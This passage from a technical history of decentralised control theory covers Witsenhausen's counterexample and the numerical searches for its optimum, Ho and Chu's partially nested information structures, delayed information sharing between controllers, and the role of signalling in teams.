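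Two variations show that the failure of linear strategies depends on the cost as well as on the linear dynamics and nonclassical information structure. According to Lu and Li, Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear strategies are optimal in a family of such problems if the cost contains no product of the two members' actions. The squared error (x1 − u2)² contains such a product, −2 × x1 × u2. If member 2 had to estimate x0 instead of x1, the product would vanish and a linear plan would be optimal, although member 2 would know no more than before. In the other variation, Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, replaced the expected cost with the induced norm, a measure of how much the system can amplify its disturbances in the worst case, and found that linear controllers are then optimal.

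### Existence, and the search for the lowest cost

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of strategies exists for any distribution of x0 with finite variance, and that its cost is at most the smaller of 1 and k²s². The bound of 1 comes from having member 1 do nothing and member 2 use y as its estimate, and the bound of k²s² from having member 1 move everything to zero. Existence needed a proof because an infinite set of strategies need not contain a best one. The optimal pair is also person-by-person optimal, and the difficulty is to find it among the other pairs with that property.

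Witsenhausen solved two special cases. When x0 is normal and one member must use a linear rule, the other member's best rule is also linear. When x0 is s or −s with equal probability, member 1's optimal rule multiplies x0 by a constant, so that x1 is either A or −A for some number A, and member 2's estimate is A × tanh(A × y), a smooth curve from −A to A. Member 1's rule is linear in this second case only because any rule that sends s and −s to opposite values is linear on those two points.

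For normal x0, the lowest known cost at k = 0.2 and s = 5 comes from numerical searches. Bansal and Başar lowered the cost of the two-valued rule to 0.365 in 1987. Deng and Yu-Chi Ho reached 0.190 in 1999 with ordinal optimisation, a method that samples many candidate strategies and tries to rank them correctly without computing each cost precisely. Their rule had four values, two on each side of zero.

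In 2001 Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli represented both members' strategies by neural networks and reached 0.1701 by adjusting the weights. In the same year Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673 by searching among rules made of straight pieces, first coarsely and then in more detail. Their best rule looks like a staircase with seven steps, one around zero and three on either side. The steps slope slightly upward, as in the two-valued case.

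Improvements since then have been in the fourth decimal place and beyond. In 2009 Li, Marden and Shamma treated the problem as a potential game and reached a cost of 0.1671 with methods by which players learn from repeated play. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reaches 0.1669 with a technique from communication engineering, the joint design of a transmitter and receiver for a noisy channel. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose lowered the figure by about two millionths in 2014 with deterministic annealing, which adds randomness to the strategies and slowly removes it to keep the search from stopping at the first local optimum. In 2017 Tseng and Tang reached about 0.16690 with a local search, while the best linear plan has a cost nearly six times as high.

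Many different methods give results within a fraction of a per cent of one another, which is decent evidence that the optimum is close to 0.1669, but not a proof. Grover, Park and Sahai found strategies whose cost stays within a constant factor of a proven lower bound for all values of k and s. In the problem with single numbers rather than long vectors, numerical comparison gives a factor of at most 8, which is far too coarse to confirm the fourth decimal.

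*Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies in Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2015) proves that if a team divides the observations and actions into finitely many cells, the best plan for the simplified problem approaches the true optimum as the cells become finer. It also proves that Witsenhausen's problem meets the conditions for this result, which justifies searching for a solution on a grid. However, the simplified problem has its own person-by-person optimal plans, and a search can get stuck in one of them. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) concerns rules close to the sloping staircases that the searches kept finding, but local optimality means only that no nearby rule does better.

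### Conditions for each member by a change of measure

Instead of searching, one can write down the general conditions for person-by-person optimality and try to solve them. The obstacle is again that member 1's strategy changes the distribution of y. In 1971 Witsenhausen set out a general model of decentralised control in which several stations act over many periods, each knowing some of the past observations and actions. The same obstacle arises at every step of this model.

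Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, use a change of probabilities to rewrite the dynamic team as a static one. In the counterexample, y is treated as pure noise, independent of x0. To correct for this, the cost of each outcome is multiplied by a weight, the true probability density of y given x1 divided by the density assumed for it. With noise of variance 1, the weight is exp(x1 × y − x1²/2). The expected cost of any pair of strategies is the same as before, but y no longer depends on what member 1 does.

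Each member's derivative now gives a condition, which Telsang and colleagues translate back into the original probabilities:

1. u2 = E[x1 | y].
2. k² × (x1 − x0) + E[x1 − u2 | x0] + ½ × E[v × (x1 − u2)² | x0] = 0.

The first condition is that member 2 should use the average of x1 given the observation. In the second, the first two terms are what member 1 would consider if member 2's estimate were fixed, and the third arises because moving x1 also moves the observation on which that estimate depends. Witsenhausen's two-valued rule fails the second condition. Under this rule member 2's estimate is almost always right, so the last two terms nearly vanish and the condition holds only where x0 is close to x1, near 5 and −5.

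Any optimal pair must satisfy both equations, but so do many pairs that are not optimal. Substituting u2 = b × y and x1 = a × x0 gives back the equations for linear plans, so all three linear pairs at k = 0.2 and s = 5 are solutions. Telsang and colleagues also present a fixed-point theorem for existence and uniqueness of solutions in suitable function spaces. The three linear pairs rule out uniqueness among all strategies in the test case, and a numerical method that solves the equations may reach different plans from different starting points.

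Telsang and colleagues prove that the person-by-person conditions guarantee team-optimality if the weighted cost is convex in all the actions. The counterexample does not meet this requirement. If x0, y and u2 are fixed and x1 grows without limit in either direction, the weight shrinks much faster than the quadratic cost grows. The weighted cost is therefore positive in the middle and falls towards zero at both ends, which is impossible for a convex function. Turning the team into a static one stops the observations from depending on the actions but makes the cost non-convex, so Radner's theorem still does not apply.

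Romvary's earlier MIT thesis, *A numerical study of Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, also starts from member 1's first-order condition. It studies the resulting equation with finite elements, which approximate an unknown function by many small pieces.

### The position at the end of 2026

In October 2026 Lu and Li partly settled the test case, which had been open for more than fifty years. They determined exactly for which k and s a linear plan is optimal, and proved that for all other values the optimal strategy has no simple description. Nobody had found a formula for the optimal strategy by November 2026, when Zhu and Başar wrote that no closed-form solution was known even with two members.

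The boundary between the two cases is a curve. If s is at most ½, a linear plan is optimal for every k. If s is larger, let q be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

s² × q × (2 − q) × (1 + q)² = 1.

A linear plan is then optimal if and only if k is at least (2 − q) × √(1 − q²). This threshold is about 1.57 at s = 1 and 1.98 at s = 5, and it approaches 2 as s grows. When k is at or above the threshold, the only optimal pair is the linear one whose a solves the equation given earlier, which has a single solution in that range. The test case has k = 0.2, far below the threshold.

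At s = 5 the linear region contains only cases in which member 1 does almost nothing. On its boundary a is about 0.9996, so member 1 removes less than a two-thousandth of the state. Whenever the penalty on moving the state is low enough for moving it to help much, the optimal rule is nonlinear. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering's *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in December 2025, studies the case in which member 1 can use only a little effort.

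Lu and Li's argument turns on very large values of x0, and it uses a joint change of exactly the kind that person-by-person optimality ignores:

1. Suppose that under an optimal plan the ratio x1/x0 settles down to some number a as x0 grows. Then a must satisfy the same equation as in a linear plan.
2. Choose a very large threshold T. Let member 1 send every x0 above T to a single value, c × T, and let member 2 answer c × T to any observation close to it.
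3. Compare the costs for a state just above T. Under the old plan the team pays about k² × (1 − a) × T², and under the new one about k² × (c − 1)² × T².
4. The new plan wins if c is close enough to 1 for the second cost to be smaller, and yet large enough that states below T hardly ever lead to an observation near c × T. If such a c exists, the original plan was not optimal.

In the test case with a = 0.958, the old plan costs about 0.00167 × T² for such a state, while the new one costs 0.0004 × T² at c = 1.1. Observations that high are also rarer under the old plan than states above T, so the linear plan cannot be optimal. Neither member's change would help alone. If only member 1 changed, the far states would go to a value that member 2 misreads, and if only member 2 changed, it would expect a value that member 1 does not use.

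For the other direction, Lu and Li use a reformulation by Wu and Verdú, in which the team chooses only the distribution of x1. The team minimises k² times the smallest mean squared change that turns x0 into a variable with that distribution, plus the mean squared error of the best estimate of x1. Lu and Li compare the normal distribution that a linear plan produces with every other distribution and obtain a condition under which the normal distribution is best. This condition is equivalent to the one in the fourth step above, so no gap remains between the two cases.

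Below the curve, then, the ratio x1/x0 keeps moving between two different limits however large x0 becomes. Lu and Li derive from this that the optimal rule is not "tame", since the ratio of a tame function to x0 always converges if the function grows no faster than a straight line. Tame functions include polynomials, exponentials, staircases with finitely many steps, and anything built from these by ordinary algebra, but not, for instance, a sine wave along the whole line.

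A staircase with seven sloping steps is tame, and so is a neural network with a fixed number of weights and the usual smooth or piecewise-linear units, so neither can be exactly optimal. Adding more steps must always help a little, which partly explains the numerical record. The theorem does not imply that the loss is large, and it is probably tiny, because the missing steps concern values of x0 many standard deviations from zero. Lu and Li's numerical test is consistent with this. They searched for plans better than the best linear one at 192 combinations of k and s, and found an improvement at 39 of the 106 points below the curve and at none of the 86 above it. A better plan exists at the other 67 points below the curve, but the gain may come only from states so rare that the search missed it. In the test case their search reached 0.1736, which is not a record. Lu and Li used AI tools to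 expand their arguments into detailed derivations.

In November 2026, Zhu and Başar extended the problem to a chain of any number of members. The first member sees the initial state exactly, and each later one sees only a noisy version of the state the previous member left. They proved that an optimal set of strategies exists for every length of chain. To get computable answers, they restricted all members except the last to linear rules. The earlier members' actions then matter to the later ones only through the variance of the current state, so one can find the best linear rules by working backwards from the end.

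With two members and k²s² equal to the noise variance, as in the test case, their formula gives the two equally good linear plans described above whenever k is small. With three members, a numerical example has three local minima. As the variance of the initial state increases, the lowest minimum switches abruptly from one of the three to another at two points, where a slight increase can call for a completely different linear plan. If only the last state counts and the variance of the initial state grows without limit, adding members barely helps linear plans, because the best one has nearly the same cost as a plan in which only the last member acts.

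## 1972: Ho and Chu on partially nested teams

Witsenhausen had shown that linear strategies can be suboptimal in an LQG team, but gave no general rule for when they are optimal. Yu-Chi Ho, a professor at Harvard, and K'ai-Ching Chu, who had just completed a doctorate there, published one in February 1972. They proved that linear strategies are team-optimal if every member whose observation depends on someone else's action also knows everything that person knew. They did this by converting such a dynamic team into a static one, to which Radner's theorem applies.

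### The model and its diagram

Chance enters the model as a vector w of jointly normal variables whose distribution every member knows. Member i observes

yi = Hi × w + the sum over the other members j of Dij × uj,

where Hi and Dij are matrices that every member knows. Each observation is therefore a linear mixture of chance and other people's actions, and Dij is zero if member j's action has no direct effect on what member i sees. The cost is quadratic and strictly convex in the actions. As in the standard formulation, each member acts once, except that someone who acts twice on the same information counts as one member with a larger action.

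Actions may affect only later observations. Ho and Chu express this as a pairwise condition that if member j affects what i sees, then i does not affect what j sees. Rotkowitz (2008) points out in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* that this condition is not enough for the results, because three members who affect one another in a loop would satisfy it and still break the proof.

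Ho and Chu draw the team as a diagram with a point for each member. A solid line runs from one member to a later one if the first member's action affects the later member's observation. A dotted line shows that the later member also has the earlier member's data, through memory or because someone passed it on. The diagram of a static team has only isolated points. One person who controls a system over time and forgets nothing appears as a chain of points with a dotted line beside every solid one.

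### Extra terms in the first-order conditions

Ho and Chu start with the search for the best joint plan, which they consider practical only when each member has very few strategies. They then relax the problem to finding a "member-by-member optimal" plan. They describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient for joint optimality, and credit Radner with the static case, in which it is sufficient.

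In a dynamic team the condition is harder even to write down. Take the two-member team used earlier to illustrate Radner's theorem, with cost (u1 + u2 − x)² + u1² + u2². Member 1 still observes y1 = x + v1, but member 1's action now shifts member 2's measurement, so member 2 observes m = x + u1 + v2. Let g2 be member 2's strategy and g2′ its slope, which is the change in u2 for each unit of change in m. Member 1's first-order condition is

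2u1 + E[u2 | y1] − E[x | y1] + E[g2′(m) × (u1 + 2u2 − x) | y1] = 0.

Without its last term, this is the condition for the static team. The last term arises because a small increase in u1 raises m, and member 2 responds by changing u2. The factor u1 + 2u2 − x is half the rate at which the cost changes with u2.

Ho and Chu's general condition has four terms of this kind. They call it "rather unsatisfactory" because the extra terms contain the strategies of later members, which the team is still trying to find. Also, if an earlier member uses a nonlinear strategy, later observations are no longer normally distributed, so the simple formulas for conditional averages don't apply.

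### Subtracting the earlier actions

An information structure is **partially nested** if member i knows everything member j knew whenever j's action affects i's observation, directly or through other members. In the diagram, each line showing influence then has a matching line showing memory or communication. Witsenhausen's problem has a nonclassical structure and does not meet this condition.

The team above does not meet it either, because member 2 does not know y1. Suppose that member 2 learns it, so that y2 = (y1, m) with m = x + u1 + v2. The team can then remove the influence of member 1's action:

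1. The members agree on a strategy g1 for member 1 in advance.
2. Member 2 sees y1 and computes member 1's action, u1 = g1(y1).
3. Member 2 subtracts this action from the measurement, which leaves s = m − g1(y1) = x + v2.
4. Anyone who knows y1 and g1 can compute s from m and m from s, so (y1, s) carries the same information as (y1, m). Neither y1 nor s depends on any action, so the team is static.

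The first-order conditions of the static team have no extra terms:

2u1 + E[u2 | y1] = E[x | y1] = y1/2 and 2u2 + u1 = E[x | y1, s] = (y1 + s)/3.

The solution is u1 = y1/6 and u2 = y1/12 + s/6. Substituting s = m − y1/6 gives member 2's strategy in terms of the actual measurement, u2 = y1/18 + m/6. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of strategies, linear or not, has a lower expected cost. The conversion between s and m depends on member 1's strategy, so a pair that is person-by-person optimal in one version of the team may not be in the other, although the optimal pairs correspond.

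The table compares the result with other arrangements. The first and last rows repeat the figures for the static team.

| Member 1 observes | Member 2 observes | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| x + v1 | x + v2 | 0.600 |
| x + v1 | x + u1 + v2 | between 0.583 and 0.589 |
| x + v1 | x + v1 and x + u1 + v2 | 0.583 |
| both x + v1 and x + v2 | both x + v1 and x + v2 | 0.556 |

The second row describes a team that is not partially nested, so a nonlinear plan might be best. The best linear plan multiplies each member's observation by about 0.19 and has a cost of 0.589. The lowest possible cost would be 0.583 if member 2 also knew y1, and no plan can do better without that information. A nonlinear plan could therefore lower the cost by at most 0.006. Chu's companion paper in the same journal issue treats structures that are not partially nested and, among other results, gives a systematic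 way to find upper and lower bounds on the cost.

The example also shows why the extra term in member 1's condition is zero in a partially nested team. Member 2's condition makes the average of u1 + 2u2 − x zero given everything member 2 knows. If member 2 knows y1, the average given y1 alone is also zero, even after weighting by the slope g2′, because g2′ depends only on what member 2 knows. If member 2 does not know y1, the average is zero over states with the same m, but the extra term averages over states with the same y1, so it may not be zero.

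For larger teams, Ho and Chu repeat the subtraction. Members whom nobody affects already have observations that depend only on chance. The next group subtracts the effects of the first group's actions, the group after that subtracts the effects of both earlier groups' actions, and so on. The argument does not depend on the form of the cost or on normal distributions, and it also works for nonlinear observations if members can undo the effects of earlier actions. Radner's theorem can therefore also apply to a partially nested team with another smooth, convex cost, though the team's best strategies may not be linear.

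The subtraction works only if the strategies are not random. Suppose member 1 adds a private random number to g1(y1). Member 2 knows y1 and g1 but can no longer compute member 1's action, so the subtraction leaves an unknown remainder. Ho and Chu note that this restriction matters in games, where players may need mixed strategies. It does not limit a team, since a team never needs to randomise, a result that Mahajan and Yüksel attribute to David Blackwell (1964).

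### The theorem and ordinary control

In a partially nested LQG team, the optimal strategies exist, are unique and are linear in each member's observations. The proof subtracts the effects of earlier actions from the observations, then applies Radner's theorem to show that each optimal strategy is linear in the resulting action-free observations. For the members who act first, these are the actual observations. Each later member subtracts only linear functions of data they already have, so their strategies are also linear in their actual observations.

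The ordinary LQG problem with one controller is a special case. The state of the system follows

x(t + 1) = F × x(t) + G × u(t) + noise,

and the controller measures y(t) = H × x(t) + noise. Treat the controller at each moment as a separate member. The action at one moment affects all later measurements, but a controller with perfect memory still has every earlier measurement, so the structure is partially nested and the best strategy is linear. This was already well known. Ho and Chu's explanation was new: the problem has a linear solution because it is a static team in disguise. The noise terms may even be correlated over time, as long as all the variables are jointly normal.

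Ho and Chu also applied the idea to a zero-sum game between two players, each of whom remembers their own measurements but does not know the other's. This structure is not partially nested, but if one player uses a linear strategy, the other faces an ordinary LQG problem and has a linear best reply. Ho and Chu therefore looked for a pair of linear strategies that are best replies to each other. The one-at-a-time condition is enough here because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and pairing strategies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium.

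Ho and Chang (1980) found that among structures with linear observations, only the partially nested ones are equivalent to a static structure. The change of probabilities described earlier does turn Witsenhausen's problem into a static team, but only by changing the cost. Rotkowitz later proved that, for the teams Ho and Chu consider, partial nestedness is the same as quadratic invariance, a condition that makes the search for the best linear strategies a convex problem. In 1968 Witsenhausen had asked whether having several local minima among linear strategies was related to linear strategies failing to be optimal in general. Rotkowitz's result connects the two, since the same structures guarantee that neither problem arises.

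The condition is sufficient for linear strategies to be optimal, but not necessary. It does not depend on the cost, so it excludes Witsenhausen's problem even for values of k and s at which a linear strategy is best. It also does not depend on how informative the missing data would be. In an example from Mahajan and Yüksel, member 1 observes x + w1 + w2, member 2 observes x + w1 and member 1's action, and the cost is (x + u1 + u2)² + u1². The team is not partially nested because member 2 does not know member 1's observation. But that observation is only a noisier version of x + w1, which member 2 already has. If member 2 received it, the best strategy would not use it, so the solution of the enlarged, partially nested problem also solves the original one. In that solution, member 1 chooses u1 = 0 and member 2 subtracts the best estimate of x.

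### Sharing with a delay of one step

The most influential application was to two controllers who run linked systems and share their measurements with a one-step delay. At time t, each controller knows its own measurements up to t and the other's up to t − 1. Controller 1's action at t − 1 can affect what controller 2 measures at t, but that action depended only on controller 1's measurements up to t − 1 and controller 2's up to t − 2, all of which controller 2 has by time t. The structure is therefore partially nested, and linear strategies are optimal. With a two-step delay, the action would affect controller 2's measurements before controller 2 had all the measurements the action was based on, and the best strategies may then be nonlinear.

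More generally, information must travel at least as fast as the effects of actions. Ho and Chu add a third system that is linked to the first only through the second. The first and third controllers can then exchange data with a delay of two steps, because an action by the third takes longer to affect the first. Similarly, in a chain of command, superiors pass their information down, and people in different branches need not talk to one another. According to *Structural Results and Explicit Solution for Two-Player LQG Systems* (2013), a system usually becomes partially nested because some parts never affect others or because effects arrive no sooner than the data. *Optimal Decentralized State-Feedback Control with Sparsity and Delays* (2013) covers networks that combine both features. In one case in *Optimal Decentralized Control with Asymmetric One-Step Delayed Information Sharing* (2013),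 one player shares its data after one step and the other never does, which is enough because influence also runs only one way. Work on learning to control an unknown system, such as *On the Sample Complexity of Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2021), also assumes that information travels at least as fast as effects.

The theorem guarantees that the optimal strategies are linear but gives no short formula for them. When two controllers share measurements with a one-step delay, and each measurement is a single number, each controller knows 2t − 1 measurements at time t. Over a hundred steps, the two would have to choose 20,000 coefficients. The usual single-controller theory avoids this with the Kalman filter, which condenses all past measurements into a running estimate of the state.

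Researchers soon found similar shortcuts for one-step delay. Başar (1978) reports in *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems* that Witsenhausen asserted in 1971 that linear strategies were optimal in this case, and that several authors then derived the solution almost independently. Sandell and Athans (1974), in *Solution of some nonclassical LQG stochastic decision problems*, proved that the optimal strategies are linear and gave explicit formulas. Kurtaran and Sivan (1974), in *Linear-quadratic-gaussian control with one-step-delay sharing pattern*, found that the optimal controller has a kind of separation property and derived equations for its coefficients.

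Başar also distinguished between controllers who share only their past measurements and controllers who share their past actions too. Sharing the actions makes no difference to a team, since its members can compute them from the measurements. In the two-member example, if member 2 also saw u1, it could add any multiple of u1 − y1/6 to its optimal strategy without changing its action, because this term is zero when member 1 follows the plan. In a game, however, different multiples give different reactions to a departure from the plan, and Başar found that sharing the actions leads to many essentially different equilibria.

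In 1980 Bagchi and Başar, in *Team Decision Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Systems*, extended the result to two controllers who act continuously but measure only at fixed times, and exchange each measurement after one interval. Neither controller learns anything between measurements, so each interval is a static team in which an action is a whole function of time. Its cost is smooth and strictly convex, so a person-by-person optimal pair is team-optimal. If the controllers take turns choosing their best responses, they approach this pair from any starting point, whatever the distribution of the uncertain quantities. If the variables are normal and the process starts from zero, every response is a linear function plus a constant, so the limit has that form too.

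To link the intervals, Bagchi and Başar also let the controllers see each other's past actions. Working backwards from the last interval, they find that the remaining cost is always a quadratic function of the estimate based on shared data, plus a number that past actions cannot change. Finally, they remove the past actions from the strategies by computing them from the measurements. Each controller's optimal action is the one that would be best if the state were known, with the shared estimate replacing the state, plus a correction proportional to the difference between the controller's own latest measurement and its predicted value.

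### Choosing what to share

Ho and Chu take the flow of information as given. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) lets the team choose part of it. Some information is shared automatically, which makes the team partially nested, and the members decide in advance which further measurements or actions to share, at a penalty.

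Extra sharing can destroy partial nestedness. If a member shares an action that had affected nobody, the action now affects its recipients, who may not know the data behind it. In one of You and Zhang's examples, member 1 sees two independent, normally distributed numbers that member 2 must estimate. Sharing the observation incurs a penalty of 1, but sharing member 1's action, a single number with no effect on the system, incurs none. If member 1's strategy is linear, the action conveys only one linear combination of the two numbers, which leaves an expected squared error of 1. A nonlinear strategy could convey both numbers by interleaving their digits.

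You and Zhang rule out such cases with two assumptions. Members do not remember or share an action that does not affect the state, and any action that does affect the state must also affect some other member's next measurement. Every sharing plan fixed in advance then leads to a partially nested problem with linear optimal strategies. Their version of Ho and Chu's theorem also allows some variables to have no randomness and some actions to go unpenalised, though the optimal strategies may then not be unique.

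For each sharing plan, they add past actions to the shared information, much as Bagchi and Başar did, compute the best strategies backwards in time with matrix equations, and then compare the plans. In a numerical example, two controllers act at two moments, learn each other's measurements one step late, and can share a measurement immediately at a cost of 0.2. In the best of the sixteen plans, controller 1 shares at the first moment and controller 2 at the second. The total cost is 46.347, including 0.4 for communication.

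This subtraction appears in controller 1's second action, which has weights of −0.038 on its first measurement and −0.060 and −0.054 on the two earlier actions when past actions are part of the shared information. Those earlier actions are −0.410 and −0.219 times the same measurement, apart from a term in controller 2's measurement. Substituting them leaves a weight of only −0.002 on controller 1's first measurement, because the first actions had already cancelled most of what that measurement revealed.

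In simulations with three members, a lower communication cost led to more sharing and a lower total cost. The method is harder to apply if members decide whether to share after seeing their data, because the decision can convey private information and the structure may no longer be partially nested. You and Zhang therefore require decisions about sharing to depend only on information that all members already have.

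## 1978 to 1980: signalling and Ho's tutorial paper

In a partially nested team, a member whose observation depends on someone else's action already knows everything that person knew. A member who lacks that knowledge can infer some of it from the action. Someone who sees a colleague leave with an umbrella learns something about the forecast, and the colleague might carry the umbrella partly to convey this. Yu-Chi Ho worked on this kind of signalling in the late 1970s, shortly before writing the 1980 tutorial.

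### Three effects of a decision

Ho spent the academic year 1977–78 at MIT, with some support from the US Office of Naval Research. In the final report on that work, Ho (1978), in *Informational Problems in Large Scale Systems*, distinguished three effects that a decision can have:

1. It affects the payoff directly.
2. It can affect what the decision maker learns before making later decisions.
3. If there are several decision makers, it can affect what the others learn. This is **signalling**.

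A single controller has to weigh an action's immediate effect against the information it provides for later decisions, a problem known as dual control. For example, an engineer might push a motor harder than the job requires to learn how it responds. In partially nested LQG teams, including a single controller who forgets nothing, members can subtract the effects of earlier actions from their measurements, as Ho and Chu showed. The measurements are then equally informative whatever the members do, so they have no reason to signal or to act just to gain information.

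Signalling therefore belongs mainly to nonclassical information structures, in which members might choose to communicate via their control actions (*On Optimal Causal Coding of Partially Observed Markov Sources*, 2010). In *Distributed Decision Making Environment*, a survey for the US Air Force, Abram, Chong and colleagues (1982) call signalling a major reason why teams with these structures are hard to optimise. A member can encode an observation in an action, but the team has to weigh the benefit against the action's direct cost.

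In *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026) study a team that faces this conflict when every observation and decision is a single bit. Member 1 sees a bit y1 and chooses a bit u1. The bit sent to member 2 is y1 if u1 is 0 and the opposite bit if u1 is 1. Noise sometimes flips the bit on the way. Member 2 sees the result, y2, and chooses a bit u2. The members win if they choose the same bit, except when y1 and y2 are both 1, when they have to choose different bits.

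Suppose, for illustration, that y1 is 0 with probability 0.7 and that noise flips one bit in ten.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Probability of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Always 0 | 0.27 |
| Always 0 | Copies y2 | 0.07 |
| Always 1 | Always 1 | 0.03 |

The members choose matching bits under both the "always 0" plan and the "always 1" plan, but "always 0" loses nine times as often, only because u1 affects y2. When y1 is 1, choosing 0 usually makes y2 equal to 1, in which case matching bits lose, whereas choosing 1 usually makes y2 equal to 0.

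The plan in which member 2 copies y2 relies on signalling, because member 1's choice of 0 lets member 2 see a noisy version of y1. This plan is person-by-person optimal. If member 1 alone switches to always choosing 1, the probability of losing rises to 0.37, and no other rule for member 1 helps either. If member 2 alone switches to always choosing 1, the probability rises to 0.73. Making both changes lowers it to 0.03, so a team that changes one rule at a time can get stuck on a plan that uses signalling when a better plan does not need it.

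Baruah and colleagues mainly ask what changes if the members also share a pair of entangled particles and base their choices on measurements of them. In the usual static version, where y1 and y2 are independent fair coin flips, ordinary strategies win at most 75 per cent of the time and entangled ones at most about 85 per cent. Projective measurements, the standard textbook kind, are optimal there. In the team with signalling, they can do worse than strategies that use no entanglement, and once the noise passes a sharp threshold the best projective pairs are no longer person-by-person optimal. This is consistent with the rule that team-optimal strategies are always person-by-person optimal, because those pairs are best only among projective ones and a member can improve on them with a strategy outside that class.

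### Job markets and communication channels

Ho, Kastner and Wong (1978), in *Teams, signaling, and information theory*, set out to unify team theory, market signalling in economics and Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which had looked unrelated. In each, one person knows something that another can learn about only from the first person's actions.

In the economic version, workers know their own ability and employers do not. Workers signal their ability through how much education they choose to get, and according to the textbook chapter *Signalling* the outcome is often inefficient. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can be evidence of ability even when the course taught nothing useful, and workers still have to pay for it. *Market signaling* (Ho and Kastner, 1978), in the same issue of the journal, models the job market as a two-person decision problem with a dynamic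 information structure. It examines when the model has several equilibria, whether its equilibria are stable, and how the cost of signalling and the noise produce threshold effects.

In a job market, a worker gains by appearing more able than they are, whereas team members have no reason to mislead one another. They only have to work out how to convey information, which is the problem Shannon studied. A sender turns a message into a signal, noise disturbs the signal, and a receiver guesses the message. Both want the guess to be right, so they form a team in which the code is member 1's strategy and the decoding rule is member 2's. The information structure is nonclassical because the receiver sees the effect of the sender's action without knowing the message.

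Person-by-person optimality guarantees very little in such a team. Suppose the message is a fair coin flip and noise flips one signal in ten. If the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always guesses 0, they are wrong half the time. The sender cannot improve this alone because the receiver ignores the signal, and the receiver cannot improve it alone because the signal carries no information. If the sender instead sends the message itself and the receiver guesses the bit it receives, they are wrong only a tenth of the time. Sending the opposite bit works just as well if the receiver also reverses the bit it receives, so the two have to agree on a code.

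Ho called communication under real-time constraints the simplest case of signalling. In Shannon's theory, the sender can collect a long series of messages and encode them together, which makes errors rare but takes time. A controller often has to act on one measurement before the next arrives. In the 1978 report, Ho therefore described the use of information theory in decentralised control, and in signalling within economic organisations, as a "difficult and wide open" area. A paper by Ho and T. S. Chang, published in January 1979, studied a small case in which the sender transmits a single bit over a noisy channel and can see exactly what arrives.

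### What this adds to the understanding of nonlinear strategies

Witsenhausen did not describe the nonlinear rule in his 1968 counterexample as communication. According to *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026), that interpretation came later. Under this interpretation, a staircase rule works because its steps are like codewords, spaced far enough apart that noise rarely causes one to be mistaken for another.

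The staircase is better because it makes x1 easier for member 2 to identify, not because it conveys more information. In the test case (k = 0.2, s = 5), the linear rule x1 = 0.958 × x0 gives member 2 about 2.3 bits of information about x0. The rule that moves the state to 4 or −4 gives at most 1 bit, because x1 has only two possible values. Yet its expected cost is 0.365, compared with 0.960 for the linear rule. Member 2 needs to know only x1, not x0, and member 1 can limit x1 to a few well-separated values.

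If member 2 had to estimate x0 instead, the message would be fixed in advance and a linear plan would be optimal, as Bansal and Başar had proved. According to *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), they used Shannon's limits on how much information a channel can carry and on how accurately someone can reconstruct a number from a given amount of information. Signalling alone therefore does not make nonlinear strategies better. They help in the counterexample because member 1 affects the quantity that member 2 has to estimate.

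The same tools give a limit on the counterexample that holds for every pair of strategies. Let P be the average squared distance that member 1 moves the state.

1. The mean square of x1 is then at most (s + √P)². Since the noise has variance 1, y conveys at most ½ × log₂(1 + (s + √P)²) bits about x0.
2. With that much information, no estimate of x0 can have an expected squared error below κ = s² / (1 + (s + √P)²).
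3. The root-mean-square distance between x1 and x0 is √P. If member 2 could estimate x1 with a root-mean-square error below √κ − √P, the same estimate would be within √κ of x0, which step 2 rules out. Member 2's expected squared error is therefore at least (√κ − √P)² whenever κ is larger than P.

Adding the cost of moving, k² × P, and choosing the most favourable P gives a lower bound of about 0.028 in the test case. The best known cost, 0.167, is six times as high. One reason for the gap is that the bound stays the same however many numbers the team handles at once. Teams that handle long lists can use better codes, so a bound that also covers them must be loose for single numbers. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* then derives a tighter bound that depends on the length of the list.

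### Signalling through the system or over a separate link

At a symposium at MIT in November 2009, the control theorist John Doyle questioned whether the counterexample was relevant. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) considers one objection, that an engineer could simply install a link between the two controllers. It answers that real links are imperfect, and that Martins had shown that with an imperfect link the optimal strategies are still hard to find and nonlinear signalling is still useful.

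*Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) compares signalling through the system with several arrangements that use a separate noisy link, giving the costs the same weights in both cases. It finds that signalling through the system can do better by an arbitrarily large factor. This result depends on the noise, since a perfect link would reduce the cost of Witsenhausen's problem to zero.

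Chen and Gündüz study a case in which the controllers have no communication link but it is clear what one should tell the other. A leader and a follower jointly steer a linear system to a target that only the leader knows, and both see the system's state exactly. The leader adds a small, normally distributed signal to its control input. When the next state appears, the follower subtracts everything it can predict, including the effect of its own action. The remainder is the leader's signal plus the system's noise, which the follower uses to improve its estimate of the target.

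The follower can make the subtraction only if it can predict the rest of the leader's action. The leader therefore bases that part of its action on information that both have, instead of aiming directly at the true target. This sacrifices some performance, as does the signal, which disturbs the system. A stronger signal raises the immediate cost but lets the follower learn faster, so Chen and Gündüz optimise its strength over time. They prove that the follower's error shrinks to zero as long as the signal keeps some strength in every direction. In their simulations the total cost is close to a lower bound calculated for a pair that can communicate directly, but they do not prove that their scheme is team-optimal.

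### Ho's tutorial of 1980

Ho's *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures* appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in June 1980. It explains the theory through one simple example and variations on it. In *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, Malikopoulos (2021) describes the example as two individuals who need to coordinate a meeting.

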